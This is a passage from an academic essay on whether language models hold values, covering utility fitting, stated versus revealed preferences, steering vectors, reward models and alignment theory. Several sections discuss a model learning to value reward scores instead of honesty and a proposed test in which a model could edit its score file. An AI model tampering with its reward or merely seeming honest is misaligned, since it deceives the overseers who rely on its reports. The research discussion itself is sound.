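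So a creature can have preferences without language, but it needs language to defend a value in an argument. The remaining dispute is whether someone who has never had a language could see her own deception as a failure even when she gained from it. No experiment on infants or animals has come close to showing that they can.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A language model first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further on judgements about which of its answers are better. Chat models have therefore learned from something like reward as well as from language.

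Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether such models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

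*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0 and a horse 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and checked whether those utilities predicted its other choices.

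The predictions improved as models grew larger. The largest models also rarely made circular choices, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Their choices were circular in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

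Some of the values were alarming. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

On these curves, *N* lives in one country are worth a single life in another when *N* = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*₁). If the gap between *b*₂ and *b*₁ is 1.15 and *a*₁ is 0.5, the exchange rate is about ten to one. If *a*₁ is 1 instead, the rate is about three to one. A large exchange rate may therefore arise partly because the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's choices.

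Coherence is also weaker evidence of values than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues had a model play various American politicians and computed utilities for them too. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), while Sanders and Donald Trump hardly agreed at all (0.13). The model could evidently produce coherent preferences for people whose values it did not share, if it had values at all. A coherent set of answers might likewise belong to a character that developers have trained the model to play.

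### Letting a model answer "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put the same questions about lives in different countries to GPT-4o. When they offered four answers that each favoured one country or the other, the model ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral answer, the model chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

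They also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A trivial change of format could therefore change a model's answers by more than a typical difference between national cultures.

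In another test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which applicant they favoured. When the models had to give reasons before rating the applicants, the results changed considerably for some values, especially long-term versus short-term thinking, but hardly at all for attitudes to hierarchy. The researchers concluded that the models largely construct their answers to suit the way researchers ask.

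This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of computer code before the questions. But all of those checks kept the forced choice, so the two studies are compatible if the model has a stable leaning that appears only when it has no neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues did treat a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, but they did not offer it a neutral answer.

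The neutral answer may not reflect GPT-4o's values either. Developers may have trained the model to say that all lives are equal, just as a hospital trains its staff to. A nurse who says it sincerely might still hurry more for some patients than for others. Her actions would help to show whether she values patients equally, but neither study observed a model doing anything of consequence.

Khan and colleagues also compared the effects of format with differences between countries, not with how much a change of format would shift one person's answers. Format affects people's answers too, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. So the study shows that these surveys are a poor way to measure a model's culture, but it doesn't show that models are less stable than people.

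*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) accounts for this instability by defining a model's values as a stable structure behind its judgements and treating each answer as one draw from a range of possible answers. This structure is what human psychology calls a latent variable, and here too, a good fit to the data does not prove that the variable causes the answers.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study by Rozen and colleagues in which models' values formed a coherent structure, in line with theories of human values, only when the researchers gave the models a personality to adopt. A system can apparently learn from text how the values of different people fit together. This weakens the argument from Schwartz's circle to inner motives, because a respondent who knew only how people talk about values might produce much the same pattern.

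### Values in ordinary conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week of people's ordinary use of Claude. They kept about 308,000 that involved some matter of judgement, and a Claude model identified the values expressed in Claude's replies.

"Values in the Wild", a study of Claude's conversations with users, found that Claude expressed 3,307 values. The most common, such as helpfulness and professionalism, concerned doing the job well. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to mention healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

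Claude may have values even though the ones it expresses vary with the subject, because a good doctor also talks about boundaries with one patient and accuracy with another. The rare cases in which Claude resists a user are more informative, since a model that only echoed its users would not resist them. But a refusal can also be a trained habit, and a model from the same family labelled the replies. The study describes what Claude says, as discursive psychologists describe what people say, and leaves open whether anything more general lies behind it.

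### From what models say to what they do

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. They asked each model which of two values mattered more to get its stated ranking, and used its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas to get its revealed ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

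| When models could give a neutral answer | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when comparing values | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers in the first task removes comparisons on which the model has no firm preference, so the rest predict its choices better. The poor result in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears, because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. Giving a model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas also did little to improve the match, and made it worse for the Claude models.

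The dilemmas are still only written questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also tested behaviour. It fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including religion and public policy, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. It then used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports a gap between the models' utilities and what they did. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence at a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences between outcomes can therefore affect how hard a model works, but a utility that fits the model's choices well does not guarantee this effect.

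*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar result in games. It measured how three models weighed their own payoffs against a partner's, first in single decisions and then in strategic games. All three gave the two payoffs about equal weight in the single decisions, but these preferences did not carry over directly to the games. According to the study, different preferences can favour the same move, so even agreement between the two settings would have been weak evidence that the preferences had carried over.

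Sometimes a model fails to act on what it has just worked out. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving around a simple grid correctly reported in three cases that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it. The researchers also inferred from the model's moves which positions it preferred. These inferred preferences predicted 29.2% of further moves before the model had reasoned about what to do, and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The same method recovered much more structure from the moves of a program that planned perfectly, so the low figures probably reflect the model's behaviour more than a weakness in the method.

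A person who did that would seem absent-minded, and nobody would conclude that she valued hitting walls. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes much the same point about models as Hausman made about people, by separating errors in a model's beliefs from preferences that differ from the ones people want it to have. With language models, researchers also have to allow for beliefs and preferences being only loosely connected to actions.

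### Looking for values inside the network

Researchers can examine a language model's inner workings more directly than a person's. As the model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find a "direction" in these numbers, meaning a particular shift that occurs when the model behaves in a certain way. They can then add that shift artificially, which they call steering, and see whether the behaviour changes.

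Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They found directions for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up by comparing a model's activations when it displayed each trait with its activations when it did not. Steering the model along a direction produced the corresponding trait. Training on certain kinds of flawed data also moved the model along these directions, and the size of the movement predicted how its character changed.

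These directions are inner causes in a clear sense, but they cause traits, which need not reflect values. A person can flatter everyone without valuing flattery. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to values. The study had two models choose between tasks such as mathematics and fiction, and found a direction that predicts how much a model favours a task. It concludes that the direction represents the model's evaluation of the task. When a model adopts an evil persona, however, the response along this direction changes sign for some tasks. The direction apparently tracks what the current character would favour, which raises the question of whose preference it represents.

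A model can also represent a value without holding it, just as the hospital manager who falsifies waiting times can understand the word "honesty" without being honest. *BACH-V* (2026) found that models have distinguishable representations of different values, and that these are active when a model interprets a definition, recognises the value in an event and reasons about a decision. Strengthening a representation made a model judge more texts relevant to that value. These results are good evidence that the model understands how honesty applies to a case, but much weaker evidence that it values honesty.

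*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction inside a model that resembles a sense of being on the right track. Steering upwards along it made a model express more confidence and go back on its reasoning less often. When the researchers trained a model to prefer a word, that word moved up the axis, although the training had not targeted the axis. But moving an option in a user's message up the axis did not make the model pick it more often. Hayden and Niv's doubts about neurons in monkeys apply here too, because a signal can rise with an option's worth without being used to make the choice.

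*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports the most careful of these experiments. Berg and Kaiser found a direction that separates passages about states such as contentment from passages about states such as dread. They had a model write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Then they had it process the same text again, adding the direction only during the passages about one place. Finally, they stopped adding the direction and asked the model which place it would continue in.

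The visible words were identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which it uses to produce new words. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the place and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. So a state that nobody had put into words influenced what the model did later.

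But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and when the model predicted the choice of someone who had never been to either place. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model stored the information as a fact about the place. This is closer to believing that a place is pleasant than to remembering having enjoyed it. In another test, one model often removed negative steering when it could, but it did not tend to give itself positive steering.

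One result bears directly on whether language is enough for having values. Berg and Kaiser compared copies of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of its training. The copy trained only to predict text hardly showed the effect, and a copy then trained on examples of good answers showed it slightly. The effect appeared mainly after developers trained the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Text alone may therefore teach a model a lot about values, while training on preferences may connect that knowledge to its choices. However, this evidence comes from one family of models, and the copy trained only on text may have hardly shown the effect because it was bad at answering questions about where to go.

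### What each view makes of these results

Realists can accept that inner states help to cause a model's choices, because researchers have changed those states and watched the choices change. But nobody has shown that a model has one lasting state that makes it favour honesty in conversation, in dilemmas and in long tasks. If steering a single direction made models more honest in all of these, whatever character they were playing, a realist should conclude that they value honesty. A realist who also accepts Scheffler's account of valuing would want to know whether models have emotions. If emotions have to be felt, that depends on whether models are conscious, which Berg and Kaiser leave open. Functionalists can judge whether models have values without first settling whether they are conscious.

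A follower of Skinner would expect a model's answers to reflect whatever its training reinforced, and would see no special role for language. The OLMo results fit this expectation well. A Skinnerian would find it much harder to explain a model that had learned only to predict text but worked steadily towards some outcome of its own.

Hayes's theory denies values to infants, since infants cannot construct them in words. The theory is harder to apply to language models, because they relate words easily but, on his view, a value also has to make an activity rewarding. A good test would be to tell a model that a tedious new task serves something it claims to value and see whether it persists longer. The donation experiment in *Value Leakage* is a step towards such a test. If persistence depended only on instructions and never on the task's purpose, Hayes would have good reason to say that models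 merely talk about values.

Dennett judges such claims by how well they predict, and by that standard the models' choices between described outcomes contain a real pattern. The pattern covers a smaller range than a person's honesty does, since it often fails to extend to games and other tasks. Dennett's verdict would change if a model's statements about its values began to predict its behaviour over weeks of varied work. These gaps would trouble Chater less, because he thinks that people also improvise from memories of what they said before. A model usually starts each conversation without such memories, so he should expect it to become more consistent if it could consult a record of its past answers.

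In Morris's terms, a model's answers show its conceived values and its choices show its operative ones, and the two agree only in part. A follower of Peirce would add that a model fully understands "honesty" only when the word has become a habit of action, and so would be more interested in the fact that the model walked into the wall than in its correct description of the wall.

The practice view leaves the question least settled. A model can say that honesty matters, give reasons and draw the right conclusions, which is much of what Brandom asks of someone who holds a value. But it will often defend the opposite just as fluently when asked, and it seldom has to answer later for what it said. The nurse went back to the relative without anyone telling her to. If a model that kept its memory between conversations likewise found a person it had misled and corrected the falsehood, even though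 this set back its own task, a defender of this view would have little reason to deny that the model was committed to honesty. A person who had never had any language but still made amends for a deception nobody had noticed would pose the opposite challenge, by showing that people can hold themselves to a standard before they can talk about one.

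## What each view implies for teaching human values to AI systems

Researchers who work on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, rarely explain what they mean by a value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values. Most of the papers use preferences in place of values, usually a record of which of two answers somebody liked better.

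### How 94 papers treat values

Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback. They sorted the 576 by number of citations and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Two of the authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Name no particular group whose values the system should follow | 91% |
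| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use some form of utility maximisation | 87% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Describe values thinly | 66% |
| Treat values as fixed | 53% |

Utility maximisation means giving each outcome a number and choosing the action with the highest expected number. A thin description of values treats them only as inputs to a calculation, while a thick one explains how people in a particular society live by them. Only 3% of the papers gave a thick description, and only 9% based values on principles.

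The choice of sample partly explains these results. All four starting papers work with people's preferences between outputs, so the papers that cite them are likely to do the same. A review that started from research on machine ethics might have found more principles. Smart and colleagues do not claim to cover the whole field, and their sample ends in 2024.

They also put their overall agreement with one another at around 85%, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%. Agreement was 75% on whether a paper defined values, but only 53% on thin and thick descriptions and 51% on whether values were fixed, so the last two rows of the table above deserve little weight. Some of their classifications are debatable too. They call Schwartz's theory monist, meaning that it recognises only one basic value, because people resolve conflicts between his values by ranking them, even though the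 theory still has ten values after they are ranked.

A researcher can use preferences as data about values without believing that values are preferences. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that its method fits the system to the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense. Still, a system can learn only what its training data contain, whatever its developers believe about values.

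### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to get more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. This inverse method is close to revealed preference, and it suits people who think values are patterns in choices.

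Suppose the program observes a nurse who always tells calm relatives the truth and always tells frightened ones that the patient will be fine. The rewards below explain her behaviour if she always picks the action with the higher reward.

| | Telling the truth | Saying "he will be fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Calm relative | 1 | 0 |
| Frightened relative | 0 | 1 |

If both 1s are changed to −1 and the nurse is anti-rational, always picking the action with the lower reward, she behaves in exactly the same way. This is because the action with the highest original reward, *R*, is always the action with the lowest −*R*. A nurse for whom every reward was zero could also behave like this out of habit.

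Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with any set of rewards, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns rewards into choices. Observing more behaviour does not help, because the anti-rational explanation fits the new observations equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough either, because "pick the lowest −*R*" is hardly more complicated than "pick the highest *R*". The program therefore needs some assumption about how people reason that it cannot get from behaviour alone.

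Nobody would seriously believe that the nurse is anti-rational. Davidson would say we can't interpret her at all without assuming she is largely rational. But Watson's theory allows two possibilities, that she put comfort first or that she lost her nerve, and assuming she is largely rational doesn't show which is true. An AI assistant might help her lie more gently if it inferred that she put comfort first, or help her find a kind way to tell the truth if it inferred that she had lost her nerve.

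Her apology suggests that she lost her nerve, but only if we already assume that apologies express regret. A program that treated apologising as just another behaviour might infer that she finds apologising rewarding. It could then recommend lying to frightened relatives and apologising the next day, since that is what she did.

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, objects that inverse reinforcement learning wrongly assumes that people act in the best way to get what they want. Some versions allow for random mistakes, but the nurse's lapses are not random, since they occur mainly with frightened relatives. LaCroix adds that asking people what they prefer is much quicker than watching them until their preferences become clear. That is true, but the experiments on choice blindness suggest that the answers need checking too.

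### Scores for pairs of answers

Developers of chatbots often do ask people, by showing them two answers and recording which one they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. A standard formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the scores into a probability that someone will prefer answer A to answer B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

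Suppose a frightened relative asks a hospital's chatbot whether a patient will recover. Answer A says gently that the doctors are worried, and answer B says that the patient will be fine. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%.

The reward model's penalty is −ln(0.77), or about 0.26, if the rater prefers A, and −ln(0.23), or about 1.47, if the rater prefers B. The training program changes the scores to reduce the total penalty, so a surprising choice changes them more than an expected one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses no separate reward model but still relies on comparisons.

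Only the difference between two scores affects the probability, so adding ten to both would change nothing. The comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is acceptable. They also hide disagreement. If 60% of raters choose A, the scores should differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That difference is the same whether every rater was slightly inclined towards A or the raters were split into two groups with firm, opposite views. In either case, a chatbot that always gave the answer with the higher score would ignore the 40% who chose B.

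A comparison also omits the rater's reasons. One rater may prefer A because it is honest and another because it is better written, but both choices train the reward model in the same way. If the nurse were a rater, she might choose A every time at a desk and still tell the next frightened relative what B says. The reward model would learn which answer she thinks better in a quiet moment, which is close to what Watson means by her values, but not her need to put things right after giving the other answer.

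Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' choices fit a utility function. Smart and colleagues question whether this is surprising, since developers train the models with methods that assume people maximise utility. Training may well explain some of the coherence in the models' choices, but comparing models before and after preference training would test this better than pointing out that the choices resemble what the methods assume.

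### Whether the reward becomes the value

Skinner equated values with reinforcers. If he was right, a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores should value high scores. Developers who hoped to teach it to value honesty might instead have taught it to value high scores for seeming honest.

LaCroix comes close to this view when he writes that, from a model's "perspective", the objective function "just is the objective". The objective function is the formula whose value training is meant to maximise or minimise. But he also describes failures of inner alignment, in which a system behaves differently from what a well-chosen objective function rewards. The trained system's aim, if it has one, can therefore differ from the aim of the training.

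Unlike a rat, which eats its food pellet, a chatbot usually never encounters its score. The training program uses the score to adjust the connections in the network, and the finished network need not represent the score. Skinner could still call the score a reinforcer because it makes some answers more likely. But then saying that the chatbot values high scores would mean only that the training worked.

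A version of Adams and Dickinson's experiment would be more informative. Developers could give a trained system a way to raise its score without answering honestly, such as editing the file that records the scores. A system that had come to value its score should use this method once it understood how it worked, while one that valued honesty should ignore it and keep answering honestly even when that lowered its score.

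We have no reason to expect every system to give the same result. A ward sister's praise might teach one nurse to value honesty and another to value praise, and their behaviour might look the same until they disagreed with her. The rewards a person or machine received are useful but inconclusive evidence of what they have come to value.

### Writing values into a machine

Another approach is to give a machine an explicit representation of each value. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) arranges values in a branching diagram. A general value such as fairness is at the top, more specific versions are below it, and conditions that a computer can check are at the bottom. Each item can have an importance, which in their examples runs from −1 for strong opposition to 1 for the greatest importance. They do not say whether values are beliefs, principles or something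 else. But a machine that consulted such a diagram before acting would have inner states that represent values and help to cause its choices. Realism about values would be true of that machine by design, whether or not it is true of people.

The main example is uHelp, an app people use to find help with everyday tasks. A group of single parents took fairness to mean a balance between giving and receiving help, because they did not want anyone to keep asking without ever offering. A group that supports older people rejected this rule because it wanted older people to feel free to ask, and it took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The diagram can contain both versions and give them different importance in different groups.

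To measure how well a group's conduct fits its values, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each condition by how well the group satisfies it, add the results and divide by the number of conditions. In their example, balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while an even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9:

alignment = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

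Because the score is divided by the number of conditions rather than by their total importance, a group that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75. Comparing this score with that of a group that had set different levels of importance would therefore be misleading.

The example also appears to contain a mistake. The first condition is that people should not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1. Someone who asked for help ten times and offered it twice would pass, with a ratio of 5. Reversing the fraction would correct this, but a program that used the printed version would favour the behaviour that the single parents wanted to prevent. An explicit model at least allows other people to find such a mistake, which would be much harder in a network trained on thousands of comparisons.

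Osman and d'Inverno also work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, three of whom agreed that justice was the most important of four medical values, followed by avoiding harm, respecting patients' decisions and doing good. The nurse could not use this ranking to decide what to say to the relative. The truth would distress him, while a lie might deprive him of his chance to say goodbye, and somebody would have to decide which harm would be greater.

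In the model, the importance of a value can change with the context. If honesty had low importance when relatives are frightened, the model would predict the nurse's lie. But then the lie would fit her values, and she would have nothing to apologise for. If honesty had high importance, the apology would make sense, but the model would not explain the lie. To explain both the lie and the apology, the model would need a separate account of what moves her to act, such as Watson's motivational system.

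### Concepts learned from other people's talk

Developers may not need to write values down in this way if language models have already learned them from text. According to a more speculative account of values as inner states, human values are largely concepts that people learn from language and then connect with reward. A child hears adults use the word "honest" in many situations and learns what the word is associated with, somewhat as a language model learns which words go together. Praise and blame then make the concept attractive, and with enough repetition, considering honesty becomes a habit.

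This resembles Hayes's explanation of how a word can make an act rewarding, but it places the concept and its worth inside the brain. It would also explain why people's values are often inconsistent, because a brain that learned values from what other people said would have no single quantity to maximise.

If the account is right, a model trained on human writing should already contain concepts much like ours, and developers would mainly have to connect those concepts to its choices. Berg and Kaiser's results offer some support, since the effect they found appeared mainly after training on preferences. However, they studied pleasant and unpleasant places, not honesty.

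The difficulty is making sure training connects the right concept with reward. Raters often can't check whether an answer is true, so they may reward answers that merely sound honest. The relative who was told "he will be fine" might have given that answer the highest rating on the day he heard it. Being honest and sounding honest coincide in most training examples, so a system could learn either one.

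A second problem is that this account describes persuasion by a good argument in much the same terms as persuasion by repetition. On this account, repeatedly pairing two ideas could gradually give one the attraction of the other. If the nurse's colleagues always mentioned compassion and reassurance together, she might come to prize reassurance without anyone having argued for it. This probably does happen, but developers would presumably want a system to respond to good arguments and resist mere repetition.

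### LaCroix's case for language

LaCroix believes that alignment depends on language in a different way. He argues that people and machines cannot achieve robust value alignment, meaning alignment close enough for what is at stake, unless they can communicate in language. An earlier draft, LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, sets out the argument in steps. It has four premises:

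1. Principal–agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure as principal–agent problems.
3. Solving a problem of unequal information requires some way to transfer information, and more complex problems require a more powerful way.
4. Language is a uniquely powerful way to transfer information.

A principal–agent problem can arise when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her. For example, a homeowner may want the best price for her house, while her estate agent wants a quick sale. LaCroix supports the first premise with a result from economics. If the homeowner knew everything the estate agent knew and did, she could write a contract that made him act exactly as she wished, even though their interests differed. Conversely, people who want the same thing can fail because they lack information. In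 LaCroix's example, one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it.

But the result about contracts assumes that the principal can enforce the contract. A hospital's staff may know that their manager falsifies waiting times and still be unable to stop him. Similarly, developers might understand a powerful AI system's aims but be unable to change them. LaCroix accepts that contracts need adequate incentives or penalties and that the economic model is an idealisation. The first premise is therefore true only where somebody can enforce an agreement, and whether anyone could enforce one with advanced AI systems is one of the main points in dispute.

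The second premise is plausible as a comparison, because developers rely on AI systems to act for them and often cannot see what the systems are doing. However, an estate agent already has interests before the homeowner hires him, while developers shape whatever aims an AI system has. Their problem therefore includes forming the system's aims as well as telling it their own. LaCroix himself says that two problems with the same structure may need different solutions.

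The third premise is hard to deny if "transfer" covers any way of getting information across, but it then includes observing behaviour, reading hospital records and examining a network's activations. LaCroix considers the objection that future technology might read values directly from someone's brain. He replies that this would still be communication in a language if people think in a "language of thought", a theory Fodor defended. Dennett rejects that theory, so this reply will not persuade everyone.

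LaCroix calls the fourth premise perhaps the most contentious. He defends it by pointing out that language is compositional, that is, the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. This lets the nurse give an instruction nobody has given before, such as "tell relatives the truth unless they have asked not to know". No known animal signal could express it. But programming languages and formal logic are also compositional, so the argument supports the need for some compositional system, though not necessarily a natural language such as English. LaCroix could reply that formal statements of values are too rigid, and the difficulties with "fairness" in uHelp give that reply some support.

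Even if all four premises were true, they would not establish the practice view. In LaCroix's argument, language carries information about values from one party to another. The values could exist as inner states before anyone mentioned them, so a realist could accept the whole argument. Brandom and Taylor make the stronger claim that language helps make something a value.

LaCroix also appeals to human development. Parents can only partly control their children, yet they pass on many of their values to them, largely by talking to them. In the draft, he reports that children begin to help other people at about 14 months but do not seem to make categorical moral judgements, or feel bound by norms, until about three, when their language is much more developed. This fits his view, but memory and self-control also improve over those years, so the timing alone does not show that language causes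 the change.

LaCroix thinks that language models do not yet have the language his argument requires, although they seem to offer a direct test of it. He maintains that they learn the form of language without its meaning, which their users supply. He also allows that a system would need only a functional understanding, meaning that it would have to use language in the right way. By that standard, it is hard to dismiss a model that can follow an unfamiliar instruction and explain the exceptions to it. LaCroix adds that a model with real understanding would support his claim if it helped people align AI systems. Only a system that achieved robust alignment without language could refute it.

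If the nurse had not yet decided how to weigh honesty against the frightened relative's comfort, an assistant that understood everything she said would still not know what to do, because she would have no answer to communicate.

### Norms, roles and written reasons

On the practice view, developers should find out what standards people would hold an AI system to, as well as what individuals prefer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2023) propose that chatbots should follow norms of good conversation, which differ between areas of life. An exaggeration that would be wrong in a scientific discussion may be fine in a story. If a relative asked a hospital's chatbot about a patient's chances, the chatbot would have to follow the norms for giving medical information, even if the relative would rather hear something pleasant.

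As Smart and colleagues explain, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumptions that preferences represent values adequately and that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broader proposal that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

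This approach deals well with the raters who split 60 to 40, because they could agree on a rule even if they still preferred different answers. The rule might be that a chatbot should never give a false prognosis but should offer to fetch a doctor. However, powerful groups may dominate the negotiations, and a role can have bad norms. In a hospital where everyone lies to relatives, a system that followed local practice would lie too. It would also miss the part of the nurse's honesty that goes beyond her job, since no rule required her to find the relative and apologise.

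Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on anthropology as well. They quote David Graeber's suggestion that value is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves in some "socially recognized form". This definition combines an inner representation with a shared practice. It fits the nurse, who judged her own lie by a standard her colleagues would recognise. Smart and colleagues also note that many researchers now replace human raters with AI models because people are slow and expensive. On the practice view, this is a serious loss because raters are among the few people in the process who could say that a standard is wrong.

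Some researchers ask people for their reasons instead of their preferences. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they thought was important to pay attention to in such a situation, and participants later judged which of the resulting values were wiser. An interview like this could reveal that the nurse lies only when she thinks someone cannot bear the truth, which no set of comparisons would show. But Chater would expect her to make up some of her reasons during the interview. This would matter less to Brandom, because others could still ask her to stand by them.

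Developers also write principles in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long "constitution" for its Claude models, which gives reasons for much of its guidance. It sets a higher standard of honesty than many people expect of one another and rules out even white lies, partly because people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and put hard truths kindly. By this standard, Claude could tell the relative that the doctors are doing all they can, if that is true, but could not say "he will be fine".

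Users can quote a public document like this when a model breaks its own rules, which they cannot do with a reward model's scores. The document does not guarantee that the model will act on it. Showing models their own rankings of values barely helped in Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas, although reading a ranking once is a much weaker intervention than training on a set of principles. Developers could test whether the reasons matter by training one copy of a model on the rules alone and another on the same rules with reasons. They could then give both copies cases the rules do not mention, such as what to do the day after a comforting lie.
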